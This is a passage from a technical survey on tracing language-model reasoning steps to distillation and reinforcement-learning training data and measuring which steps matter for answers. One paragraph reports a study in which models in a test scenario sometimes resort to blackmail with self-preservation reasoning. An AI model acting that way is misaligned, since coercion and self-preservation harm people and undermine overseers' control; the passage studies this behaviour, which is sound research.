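Choosing the longest response, which doesn't require the teacher's probabilities, achieved 1.7 of the 2.5 points. Choosing by proportion, which removes most of the advantage of length, achieved only 0.2. Counting teacher sentences therefore gained 0.8 points over choosing the longest response, but this benefit depends on the threshold $\beta$. Accuracy was 58.0% with a $\beta$ of 0.05, 58.7% with 0.1 and 57.6% with 0.15. All three beat random choice, but the last is slightly worse than choosing the longest response.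 The experiment gives only weak support to the idea that the teacher sentences themselves help.

Other researchers prefer traces that are easier for the student. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026) have a teacher correct the student's mistakes in several ways. They keep the correct solution whose first eight sentences after the mistake have the highest average log-probability under the student. They report the best average accuracy on five benchmarks for both students, but they use different models and training data, so the results aren't directly comparable.

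In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained five students on traces from 11 teachers. Qwen2.5-7B reached 52.0% with traces from Qwen3-8B but only 40.7% with traces from GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger reasoner. The best traces were moderately unfamiliar to the student, with tokens that had a low probability but still ranked near the top of its predictions. Counting teacher sentences could favour traces that are too unfamiliar, though Liu and colleagues limit this risk by comparing only responses from the same teacher. A separate approach is to select by a step's effect on the answer.

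### From a teacher to a training example

A teacher label doesn't show that the student learned the sentence from the teacher's traces. A high teacher probability may only mean that the sentence is a sensible continuation, which the student could have learned from other data if it was trained further after distillation. But a boosted sentence's high probability may come entirely from the teacher's traces, even though the original student could already write the sentence.

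The effect of the distillation data is easier to measure without the teacher. The original student is the model that we would have if we removed the whole distillation set, provided that there was no other training in between. The quantity

$$\log p_D(s \mid c) - \log p_S(s \mid c)$$

is therefore the result of a counterfactual retraining experiment that has already taken place. Here each $p$ is the probability of the whole sentence, not the geometric mean. For "Wait, that's wrong." the two probabilities are 0.324 and 0.0032, so the distillation set as a whole made the sentence about 100 times more likely and raised its log-probability by 4.6.

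An analyst could then look for the training traces behind that increase. No published study seems to do this. Kou and colleagues scored sentences in traces distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but against an average of correct answers. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines the task of detecting which data a model was distilled on, not of tracing where a sentence came from. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) identifies the teacher from written responses alone.

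The search could combine provenance tracing with the gradient methods described earlier:

1. Select the sentences whose log-probability rose most during distillation, whether their label is teacher or boosted.
2. Compute the gradient of each sentence's log-probability given its original prefix.
3. Score every sentence in the teacher's training traces against that gradient. This divides both sides of the comparison.
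4. Replace the highest-ranked traces, train the original student again, and measure how far the log-probability of the generated sentence falls.

Step 3 takes much less compute than searching pretraining data, since a distillation set may contain only a few thousand traces. But Liu and colleagues trained their students on each trace five or six times, so the finished model may assign very high probability to the sentences it learned from. Ordinary gradients could then fail to identify the source, as in the controlled benchmark of invented facts. Log-odds scores would help, as would adding up scores from checkpoints saved early in fine-tuning.

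For step 4, the best replacement is another teacher's response to the same question. Deleting a trace also removes the question, so a drop in probability might have nothing to do with the teacher's wording. Liu and colleagues already have responses from both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B to the same mathematics questions. The analyst could replace the 100 highest-ranked DeepSeek-R1 traces with GPT-OSS-120B ones, do the same for 100 random traces in a second run, and compare the two drops in probability over several random seeds.

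## How can steps learned by reinforcement learning be traced?

Developers have the training text before they pretrain or fine-tune a model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates part of its training data during training, as *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes. The dataset usually contains only questions and a way to check the answers, so a step may come from a rollout that nobody saved.

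An analyst can trace a reasoning step to a prompt, a rollout or a single step within a rollout. Prompt scores are the most useful for choosing data, because developers choose the prompts. But a prompt contains no reasoning, and the model may answer it differently each time. Training updates the parameters using the rollout, and a step in the rollout is the natural counterpart of a step in a generated trace.

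### What one step contributes to an update

GRPO samples several rollouts for each prompt and compares their rewards. In the version that Fetanat (2026), in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, describes, a rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$ has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Leaving aside the terms that keep the model from changing too fast, step $k$ of the rollout pushes the parameters in the direction

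$$A_i \, \nabla \log p(s_i^{(k)} \mid c_i^{(k)}).$$

The advantage doesn't depend on $k$, so it is the same for every step in a rollout. Some versions also divide by the rollout's length, which doesn't change how its steps compare with each other.

Suppose a model answers (7 - 4) * 7 five times and gets it right four times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct rollout an advantage of 0.5 and the wrong one an advantage of −2. If a correct rollout contains "7 - 4 = 3", "Note that 7 is a prime number" and "3 * 7 = 21", the update reinforces all three, including the useless remark about primes. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) notes that rewarding only the answer may lead to worse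 reasoning strategies, and *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar point in its title.

This error tends to average out over many rollouts, because a remark that doesn't affect the answer should appear in wrong rollouts too. If all five rollouts contained it after the same prefix, its gradient would be multiplied by 4 * 0.5 − 2 = 0. In a small group, though, such a remark can easily appear more often in the correct rollouts by chance.

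To trace a generated step $s$ with prefix $c$, we can put the update into the TracIn formula. With step size $\eta$, the score for one step of one rollout is

$$\eta \, A_i \, \nabla \log p(s_i^{(k)} \mid c_i^{(k)}) \cdot \nabla \log p(s \mid c).$$

A negative advantage reverses the sign of a rollout's influence. If the wrong rollout contained "7 - 4 = 3" followed by a faulty multiplication, its correct subtraction would count against the same subtraction in the generated trace. An analyst who looked only at successful rollouts would miss this. Fetanat also points out that a group whose rewards are all equal has no advantage signal, so a model learns almost nothing from problems it always gets right.

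Other algorithms allow the advantage to vary within a rollout. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which GRPO builds on, trains a second model called a critic to predict the reward from the text so far. *Pinpointing Crucial Steps* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead adjusts each step's advantage according to its estimated contribution to the answer. For either method, the formula above needs a separate advantage for each token or step.

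### How one prompt affects later rollouts

Removing a prompt early in training changes the model, which then writes different rollouts. Suppose an early prompt raises the chance of starting inside the parentheses from 10% to 30%. In a later batch of 1,000 rollouts on similar problems, about 300 start that way instead of 100. A score computed at that point credits those rollouts but does not account for the early prompt's role in producing about 200 of them.

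Adding up scores over checkpoints, as TracIn does, doesn't solve this. Hu and colleagues explain that TracIn tracks how data changes the model over time but not how the model changes the data. Their method avoids the problem by measuring influence only within one round of training.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, estimate the effect over several rounds. They imagine removing one use of a training sample, continuing training with newly sampled rollouts, and measuring the change in the final model. To avoid retraining, they follow the small difference $\Delta$ that the removal makes to the parameters. At each later update it becomes

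$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = (I - \eta H)\,\Delta + B\,\Delta_0.$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the loss on the current batch, and $\Delta_0$ is the difference at the start of the round, when the model sampled its rollouts. The first term carries the difference through the update. The second accounts for the different rollouts the changed model would sample, and $B$ describes how they alter the update.

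In a simulated lunar landing task, some samples looked harmful in the short term but helped in the long run. Liu and colleagues also tested their scores on two simulated robots by removing subsets of the data, retraining with new rollouts, and correlating the predicted effects with the actual ones:

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| First term only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
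| Both terms | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Following the difference through later updates helped, but accounting for changed rollouts added almost nothing. This is encouraging because the first step takes less compute. However, the test covered only two rounds of training, and Liu and colleagues say the effect on sampling may not always be small. They tested control tasks and a language model trained to be less toxic, but not reasoning. In reasoning training, a new behavior such as checking an answer could spread over hundreds of rounds, so changed rollouts may matter more.

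### Scoring prompts with CROPI

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, score prompts to choose training data. Their method, CROPI, avoids generating new rollouts for every candidate prompt. In their setup, generating a batch of rollouts took 320 seconds, while computing and applying gradients took 36 seconds.

Before training, the starting model writes several rollouts for each prompt. At a later checkpoint, CROPI estimates the prompt's gradient from these $K$ old rollouts:

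$$\hat g = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{A_i}{n_i} \sum_{j=1}^{n_i} \frac{p(o_{ij})}{p_0(o_{ij})} \nabla \log p(o_{ij}).$$

Rollout $i$ has $n_i$ tokens, and $p(o_{ij})$ and $p_0(o_{ij})$ are the probabilities that the current and starting models give to its $j$-th token. The ratio of $p(o_{ij})$ to $p_0(o_{ij})$ gives more weight to tokens that have become more likely. CROPI compresses the gradient and computes its cosine similarity with the average gradient for a small set of validation questions. It then trains with GRPO on the top 10% of prompts for 100 or 200 steps, scores all the prompts again and repeats.

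Zhu and colleagues used up to 47,000 mathematics problems and three models: Qwen2.5-Instruct with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They compared CROPI with several baselines on the smaller Qwen model. These are the average accuracies on GSM8K and MATH, the two benchmarks that supplied its validation questions, after 1,000 steps:

| Training prompts | Accuracy |
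|---|---|
| All prompts, GRPO | 69.42% |
| All prompts, DAPO (drops groups with equal rewards) | 66.09% |
| 10%, chosen once by pass rate | 69.26% |
| 10%, chosen once for pass rates near one half | 69.07% |
| 10%, chosen once by influence | 68.70% |
| 10%, chosen at random in each phase | 68.04% |
| 10%, chosen by influence in each phase (CROPI) | 70.26% |

CROPI's main benefit is speed. It matched training on all prompts in 2.66 times fewer steps, and reached 70% accuracy 2.17 times faster even counting the time spent choosing prompts. Its best accuracy within 2,000 steps was 71.05%, only slightly higher than the 70.17% from training on all prompts. With the other two models, CROPI also finished slightly ahead on their target benchmarks.

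Choosing prompts by influence only once did worse than using all of them, which suggests that a prompt's influence changes during training. The starting model succeeded in 75% of its attempts at the 100 highest-ranked prompts in the first phase, but in only about 53% of its attempts at those chosen later. As training continued, the updated model's success rate on its own highest-ranked prompts rose from 75% to 87%.

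CROPI's scores would be a weak basis for tracing a reasoning step. After 200 training steps, Zhu and colleagues compared estimated gradients with gradients from new rollouts for 50 prompts. The cosine similarity was above 0.6 for 40 of the prompts, but only 28.8% of each prompt's closest matches stayed the same. CROPI also assigns a gradient of zero to any prompt that the starting model always failed, even if the current model has begun to solve it, so it could miss the prompts that taught the model something new. It scores rollouts from before training, while the model learned from rollouts it generated later.

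### Scoring rollouts with I-PPO

Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, score the rollouts the model is about to learn from. Their method, Influence-Guided PPO (I-PPO), adds a filter to each round of PPO:

1. The model writes eight rollouts for each of 64 questions.
2. I-PPO computes the average gradient of the loss on a validation set of worked solutions that people prefer.
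3. It computes the gradient of each rollout's PPO loss and takes the dot product with the validation gradient.
4. It discards rollouts with negative scores and weights the rest in proportion to their scores.
5. The model trains on what is left. Training stops when no rollout has a positive score.

Shu and colleagues tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, physics and everyday social reasoning. The baselines were GRPO, PPO and the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning. I-PPO was significantly better in 36 of 45 settings. The table shows the percentage of sampled answers that were correct on GSM8K:

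| Model | Fine-tuned | GRPO | PPO | I-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rho-1B | 39.3 | 39.7 | 40.3 | 46.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 60.0 | 61.3 | 62.0 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.6 | 61.1 | 59.1 | 69.9 |
| Phi-3-4B | 65.4 | 68.9 | 67.7 | 73.4 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 33.0 | 51.1 | 55.7 | 68.3 |

Discarding half the rollouts at random worked less well, so the scores contain useful information. But I-PPO also guides reinforcement learning with the worked solutions in the validation set, which the GRPO and PPO baselines don't use, and some of the gain may come from those solutions.

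They chose PPO because the rollouts in a GRPO group depend on each other. In the five-rollout example, removing the wrong answer would leave four equal rewards, so the advantages of the other rollouts would fall from 0.5 to 0. The wrong rollout's gradient score doesn't include this effect.

#### Correct answers with faulty reasoning

Shu and colleagues then asked whether negative scores pick out unfaithful reasoning. GPT-4o sorted the rollouts with correct answers into sound reasoning and three kinds of problem: faulty logic, nonsense and skipped steps. Its labels matched human judgment in 93% of a sample of 100. These are the results for mathematics:

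| Model | Faulty logic, negative / positive score | Skipped steps, negative / positive score |
|---|---|---|
| Rho-1B | 9.1% / 3.6% | 30.4% / 18.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.5% / 1.8% | 28.1% / 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.7% / 0.6% | 25.7% / 13.1% |
| Phi-3-4B | 1.9% / 0.6% | 23.1% / 10.7% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 2.1% / 0.8% | 27.3% / 11.4% |

Nonsense was rare, at most 1.7%. All these problems were at least as common among rollouts with negative scores, but most of those rollouts had none, so a negative score is weak evidence that a particular trace is unfaithful.

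Most of the flagged rollouts had only skipped steps, so the flags may reflect style more than faithfulness. One stated that a shop with 14 cats and a 2:3 ratio of cats to dogs has 21 dogs, without showing the multiplication. The validation gradient comes from written-out solutions, so rollouts may score higher simply because they resemble those solutions. In a separate analysis, Shu and colleagues found that rollouts with positive scores tended to contain explicit step-by-step arithmetic.

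In another example, a reader has gone from page 60 to page 90 of a 210-page book in an hour. The model correctly calculated that 120 pages were left, then wrote 60 - 90 = -30 for the pages read, dropped the minus sign and correctly answered 4 hours. I-PPO gave the whole rollout a slightly negative score and discarded it. Scoring each step separately might have kept the first calculation and removed only the second.

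### Finding the rollouts behind a behavior

CROPI scores whole prompts and I-PPO scores whole rollouts, so neither traces a generated step to a specific step in a rollout. Both measure influence on the average of a validation set. In *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the current batch instead of a validation set. They discard rollouts whose gradients point against the batch average, assuming that most of the batch is helpful. This can improve training, but the score doesn't measure a rollout's influence on any particular behavior.

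*Which Rollout Taught It That?* tested whether gradient scores could find rollouts containing the planted nonsense word. It measured how often a method ranked a rollout with the word above one without it from the same group, after adjusting for how likely the model was to write each rollout. Chance is 0.5. Similarity to the word's gradient scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in three training runs. On new rollouts sampled from the second run's model, that run's score fell from 0.62 to 0.53. So a positive result from one run could easily be luck.

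The experiment had to use new rollouts from a saved checkpoint because the training logs contained only hashes of the rollouts that had taught the model the word. A hash is a short code from which nobody can recover the original text.

### Records for tracing a single step

A lab that wanted to trace single steps would need to keep:

- the exact tokens of every rollout, with its prompt and group
- the rewards, and the advantage of each token
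- the probability of each token when the model sampled it
- the order of the updates, their step sizes and the rollouts used in each
- regular checkpoints, ideally with the optimizer's internal state.

The text of the rollouts takes up much less space than model checkpoints. Fetanat's runs used 32 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt, or about a million rollouts over 4,000 steps. If each rollout had 500 tokens, storing the tokens and their probabilities would take about 4 gigabytes. Each checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes without the optimizer state, so saving one every 100 steps would take 560 gigabytes.

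These records would also narrow the search. An analyst can compute the log-probability of the generated reasoning step under each checkpoint, with its prefix fixed, and see when it rose. If most of the increase came between training steps 1,200 and 1,300, the analyst can start with the 25,600 rollouts from that period, cut them into reasoning steps, and score each one with the formula above.

Earlier prompts may still have made those rollouts possible. To include such effects, the analyst could return to an earlier checkpoint, set the advantages of the suspected kind of step to zero, and continue training with new rollouts. The steps would remain as context for the rest of each rollout, but the model would no longer get direct reward for writing them.

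## Which steps matter for the answer, and is it better to train on those alone?

The training data behind a step helps explain the answer only if the answer depends on that step. Suppose a model solving (7 - 4) * 7 remarks that 7 is a prime number before answering 21. If it would answer 21 just as often without the remark, tracing the remark to a page about primes doesn't help explain the answer.

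Let $p$ be the probability that the model writes the step at this point. Let $a_1$ be the probability of the final answer if it does, and $a_0$ the probability if it writes something else. From this point, the answer has the probability

$$V = p\,a_1 + (1-p)\,a_0.$$

If a document changes $p$ by a small amount $\Delta p$ and affects nothing else, the answer's probability changes by $\Delta p\,(a_1 - a_0)$. An influence score estimates $\Delta p$. Estimating $a_1 - a_0$ takes a separate experiment on the finished model. This experiment divides the response into steps but uses no training data.

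### Resampling from a sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) estimate this dependence by resampling the model's trace. For each sentence, they sample 100 continuations that start just before it and 100 that start just after it. They compare the two sets of final answers using KL divergence, which is zero when the answers have the same distribution.

The model often rephrases the original sentence, which would hide the sentence's effect. The method therefore converts sentences to lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and keeps only the continuations whose first sentence differs enough from the original. For example, suppose $p$ is 0.9, $a_1$ is 0.95 and $a_0$ is 0.15. Then $V$ is 0.87, so the unfiltered comparison is between 0.95 and 0.87, while a perfect filter would compare 0.95 with 0.15.

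The study tested a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on ten difficult mathematics questions, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each. Sentences that stated plans or expressed uncertainty, including backtracking, changed the answer more than sentences that stated recalled facts or calculations. An average trace had 144 sentences, so at about 100 continuations per sentence, the method needs roughly 14,400 per trace.

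One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four bits to get 20, and its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, fell over several sentences. That chance rose sharply at the sentence where the model decided to convert the number to decimal. Stopping the model there and requiring an answer would have missed the sentence's importance, because the model hadn't done the conversion yet.

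Removed ideas can also return later in the trace. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore keep only continuations in which the removed sentence's content never reappears. They applied this to four models in a test scenario where the models sometimes resort to blackmail. All kinds of sentence looked about equally important under the earlier measure, but under the stricter one, planning sentences stood out as important and sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on the decision. Tracing the self-preservation sentences to training data would therefore do little to explain why the models chose blackmail.

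Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use a simpler measure, the step's advantage, which is $a_1 - V = (1-p)(a_1 - a_0)$. A step that the model nearly always writes therefore has a small advantage even if the answer depends on it completely. In the example above, the advantage is 0.08, below their threshold of 0.1 for calling a step consequential.

They found that consequential steps were relatively rare. In one geometry trace, two sentences suggested that the model might have made an error. The first left the probability of the model's final answer unchanged, while the second, which uncovered a sign error, raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the traces were poor at identifying the consequential steps, so an analyst can't safely rely on reading alone to choose which steps to trace.

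With thinking mode on, the share of a 1.7-billion-parameter model's responses that were likely to succeed from the first step onward rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues conclude that the model has effectively solved these problems before the response begins. However, they estimate this likelihood by letting the model finish its reasoning. The result shows that the model reliably reaches the answer by reasoning, and it may still need that reasoning.

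### Deleting steps from a fixed trace

AttriCoT, the method that Wei and colleagues use to measure dependence within a trace, requires much less computation because it never generates new text. It fits an equation for each unit $t$ of the response, where a unit is a step or part of the answer:

$$\bar\ell_t = \gamma_t + \sum_{j} \beta_{jt}\, x_j.$$

Here $\bar\ell_t$ is the unit's average log-probability per token, and the sum covers every earlier unit, including parts of the question. $x_j$ is 1 if unit $j$ is present and 0 if it has been deleted. In the default version, which deletes one unit at a time, $\beta_{jt}$ is the drop in $\bar\ell_t$ when unit $j$ is missing. If deleting "7 - 4 = 3" lowers the average log-probability of "3 * 7 = 21" from −0.1 to −0.9, the coefficient is 0.8.

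To evaluate the scores, Wei and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked units together and measured how far the log-probability of later units fell, using four reasoning models and five datasets. On GSM8K, the total drop was 3% to 19% larger with AttriCoT's rankings than with those from the best version of a *Thought Anchors* method that hides a sentence from later tokens. AttriCoT also did better in nearly all the other comparisons. However, the test suits AttriCoT, which also deletes units and measures log-probability, and the comparison didn't include the resampling method.

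Deleting one step at a time can miss the importance of redundant steps. If a trace contains both "7 - 4 = 3" and "so the parentheses equal 3", deleting either one may change very little, so both get low scores even though the multiplication depends on having one of them.

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) instead delete steps one after another as long as the model can still reach the correct answer. Across five models and two mathematics benchmarks, this left between 18% and 31% of the steps. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) likewise reports that only a small subset of steps causally influences the answer.

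But deleting steps in random order worked almost as well, leaving 22% to 33%. A trace may therefore contain many small sets of steps that are each enough for the answer. If so, a step's presence in one of these sets is weak evidence that the answer depended on it.

### Making the model forget a step

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, change the model instead of the text. For a step $s$ with prefix $c$, their method works as follows:

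1. Have the model answer immediately after the prefix, before it writes the step. Call this answer $a$.
2. Train a copy of the model to make $s$ less likely after $c$, with a penalty on changes to its other predictions.
3. Compute the average log-probability of $a$ after $c$ under both models. The absolute difference is the step's credit.

This is closely related to training data attribution. If the second stage were a single small update, the change in the answer's log-probability would be proportional to

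$$\nabla \log p(s \mid c) \cdot \nabla \log p(a \mid c),$$

which is the kind of product that TracIn uses, with the step in the place of a training example. However, the step is the model's own output, so the credit doesn't identify the data that taught the model to write it.

Forgetting high-credit steps changed the model's answers much more often than forgetting low-credit ones, while accuracy on unrelated questions was similar. Deleting the lowest-credit steps from 50 correct traces preserved accuracy better than deleting steps chosen by attention or entropy, especially when many steps were removed.

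The credit has no sign, so a step that supports the answer can score the same as one that works against it. The method also uses the answer the model would have given before the step, so if a step corrects a mistake, its credit may measure its connection to the old, wrong answer.

### Rewarding answers doesn't make the reasoning matter

Reinforcement learning can raise accuracy without making the answer depend more on the trace. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* measures this dependence by cutting off the trace after each token and making the model answer immediately. It compares the probability of the final answer at each cut with its probability after the full trace, using a divergence that is zero when the two probabilities are equal. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is this divergence averaged over all cuts.

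For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, CIR fell on 19 of 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks after reinforcement learning on them. It ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks.

A low CIR can be misleading. If the first tenth of a trace determines the answer, only cuts within that tenth contribute, so CIR can't be much higher than 0.1. A second experiment gives stronger evidence by comparing the reasoning model with the same model trained to answer without reasoning. On tasks where CIR and a measure of reasoning clarity were both low, the model that answered directly was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average. On the other tasks, the reasoning model was 18 points more accurate.

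Two changes to training made the answer depend more on the reasoning. Fine-tuning on 64 worked traces before reinforcement learning raised final CIR from about 0.05 to 0.4 on eight tasks where it had been low. Adding CIR to the reward also raised CIR, with similar accuracy. So how a model is trained can determine whether tracing a reasoning step helps explain the answer.

### Choosing whole traces

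If only some steps matter, training on those alone might produce a better model. The simpler alternative is to keep or discard whole traces. *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* (Humane, Cudrano et al., 2025) does this with EK-FAC scores, without dividing the training traces or the responses into steps.

They first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on LIMO, a small set of mathematics questions with long traces. Next, they found the questions in MATH500 that the model got right only after fine-tuning, and those it got right only before. They gave each training trace two average influence scores, one for the newly correct responses and one for the newly incorrect ones. They removed the 10% of traces that helped least with the correct responses and most encouraged the incorrect ones, then trained again.

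| Training data | GSM8K | OlympiadBench | AMC23 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% removed by influence | 81.1% | 8.8% | 11.6% | 16.5% |
| 10% removed at random | 78.4% | 8.7% | 10.9% | 15.1% |
| 10% removed by text similarity | 80.2% | 8.8% | 8.1% | 15.5% |
| 10% removed by perplexity | 80.5% | 8.0% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| All traces | 77.2% | 6.9% | 8.1% | 12.0% |
| No fine-tuning | 59.6% | 5.0% | 7.8% | 29.7% |

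Influence-based pruning did best or tied for best among the fine-tuned models on all four benchmarks, though every model scored below 1% on AIME 2024. But random pruning also beat the full dataset on all four, which suggests that chance differences between runs are large, and Humane and colleagues trained only once per setting. When they used the same scores to prune data for a Qwen model, no method was consistently better.

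*On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) shows that selecting whole traces by their average log-probability favours those with long steps, because the first token of each step tends to be unlikely. Suppose every first token has a log-probability of −2 and every other token −0.2. A trace with 10-token steps then averages −0.38 per token, while one with 50-token steps averages about −0.24, even if the reasoning is equally good.

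More likely traces aren't always better for training either. In *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026), these traces gave faster early gains, especially for small models, but larger models benefited increasingly from less likely traces with longer training. Teacher-guided selection also keeps or discards whole responses, although it scores their sentences first.

### Giving some steps more weight

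Liu, Wu and colleagues (*AIR*, 2025) score the steps of training traces using retrieval heads, the attention heads that copy information from earlier text. They rank all the attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model by how reliably each one copies, then disable the top 5% by making them attend equally to every position. A step's score is the resulting average increase in loss on its tokens, so steps that rely heavily on copied information score highly.

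They then fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model with double weight on the highest-scoring 20% of steps, and rescale the weights so that their average stays at 1. If all steps are equally long, those steps get a weight of about 1.67 and the others about 0.83.

The training data was s1K-1.1, a curated set of 1,000 questions with traces from DeepSeek-R1. Liu and colleagues compared four ways of weighting the same traces:

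| Steps with extra weight | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 94.4% | 60.6% |
| Random 20% | 56.7% | 94.0% | 61.6% |
| Highest entropy 20% | 63.3% | 93.8% | 64.1% |
| Highest AIR score 20% | 66.7% | 95.6% | 65.7% |

The random control shows that extra weight alone doesn't help. Compared with entropy, AIR solved one more of the 30 problems on AIME, nine more of the 500 on MATH500 and three more of the 198 on GPQA. These differences are small. Liu and colleagues also compared different weights and shares of steps on the same benchmarks, and the settings they chose were the best of those they tried, so the gains may be smaller on new questions.

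*AIR* also includes a version that selects whole traces. It chose 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000 by the relative increase in loss over the whole trace. Its average accuracy, with AIME 2025 included, was 67.1%, compared with 70.3% for the version that weights steps. However, the two versions trained on different questions, and the step-level version started from the curated set, which already gave 65.4% without weighting. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same pool.

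### Training only on important segments

*Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* leaves the less important parts of a trace out of the loss. It measures importance with integrated gradients. This method gradually changes the input from blank tokens to the real text and adds up how strongly each token affects the prediction of the correct answer along the way.

A segment's strength is the sum of its tokens' absolute scores divided by the square root of its length. Its consistency is the absolute value of the signed sum divided by the sum of the absolute values. For example, three tokens with scores of +3, −1 and +2 have a strength of about 3.5 and a consistency of 0.67. Consistency measures cancellation among the tokens within a segment, and the same ratio could measure cancellation across steps.

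The method selects segments from strongest to weakest until they make up 70% of the total strength, then drops any with a consistency above 0.8, on the grounds that these often contain shallow explanations or badly wrong turns. This leaves about a third of the segments, which contain 45% of the tokens. The model still reads the other segments as context but isn't trained to predict them.

The experiments used 817 LIMO questions and six benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy when the model always chose its most likely token (greedy) and when it sampled several responses per question:

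| Model | All segments, greedy | Selected, greedy | All segments, sampled | Selected, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.8% | 46.9% | 50.9% | 51.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.1% | 64.5% | 65.5% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44.2% | 45.6% | 43.4% | 45.0% |

Selective training did better in every comparison and produced shorter responses. However, the greedy results are noisy. For the smallest model, selection gained four problems out of 30 on AIME 2024 but lost four out of 40 on AMC23. The gains in the sampled results, which are more reliable, are only 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

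Further tests on the smallest model suggest that the choice of segments matters a little. Training on a random third of the segments gave 45.1% accuracy with greedy decoding and 50.8% with sampling, almost the same as training on all of them. Removing the unimportant segments from the traces altogether reduced accuracy to 43.9% and 49.2%. So a segment can be useful as context even when training the model to predict it doesn't help.

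The baseline trains on every token of every trace. No version selects whole traces by the same score, so the experiment can't show whether selecting segments is better than selecting whole traces.

### Step credit during reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues offer a closer comparison of step-level and whole-response training, but in reinforcement learning. Making the model forget every step of every rollout would take too much compute, so they score the steps of only 1,000 correct traces and label the top 40% as important. They then train a separate 4-billion-parameter model to predict these labels, and their training method, IGPO, uses its predictions.

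IGPO rewards correct, short responses. When a correct rollout has a positive advantage, IGPO gives its unimportant steps only part of that advantage. When a correct rollout has a negative advantage because it is too long, IGPO doesn't penalize its important steps. The whole-response baseline, TLMRE, also rewards short correct answers but gives every step in a rollout the same advantage.

| Model | Method | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
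|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Before training | 54.5% | 7,754 |
| | TLMRE | 62.2% | 4,046 |
| | IGPO | 62.9% | 3,319 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Before training | 69.4% | 6,557 |
| | TLMRE | 73.7% | 4,233 |
| | IGPO | 73.9% | 2,491 |

Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the step-level method was slightly more accurate than TLMRE for both models. Its main advantage was shorter responses, with 18% fewer tokens for the smaller model and 41% fewer for the larger one. A stronger length penalty might also shorten TLMRE's responses, so it would help to compare the two methods' accuracy at equal length.

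### Importance in a trace and value as training data

AIR scores and integrated gradients measure how the parts of one trace relate to each other or to its answer, with the model's parameters fixed. A training-side influence score, which can differ widely from both, estimates how learning from a step would change the parameters and how that change would affect other responses.

Suppose a training trace contains "3 * 7 = 21". The answer may depend entirely on this step, but if the model already gives it a probability of 99.9%, giving it extra weight in training will change the parameters very little. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* found that important segments were more predictable than unimportant ones, so the model probably has less to learn from each of their tokens.

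A step can also be unnecessary in its own trace but useful for training. A model that has already found 21 doesn't need to check it by expanding the parentheses, but learning to check could help with harder problems. Kou and colleagues found weak evidence for this when they removed exploration from their training traces.

AIR also scores steps with a 7-billion-parameter model but trains a 32-billion-parameter one. Its scores measure how much the smaller model's retrieval heads help it predict a step, so they may not reflect what the larger model has yet to learn.

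The gains from weighting steps are therefore only indirect evidence for assigning credit to individual steps in the training data rather than to whole traces. They suggest that some parts of a trace are more useful to train on than others, but the weights don't estimate what any part taught the model. A more direct test would calculate the influence of each reasoning step in the training data on a separate set of correct answers, then train one model on the highest-scoring steps and another on the highest-scoring whole traces. Both models should use the same pool of traces and learn from the same number of tokens, and the first should still receive the rest of each trace as context.

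## How can a step-level attribution be checked?

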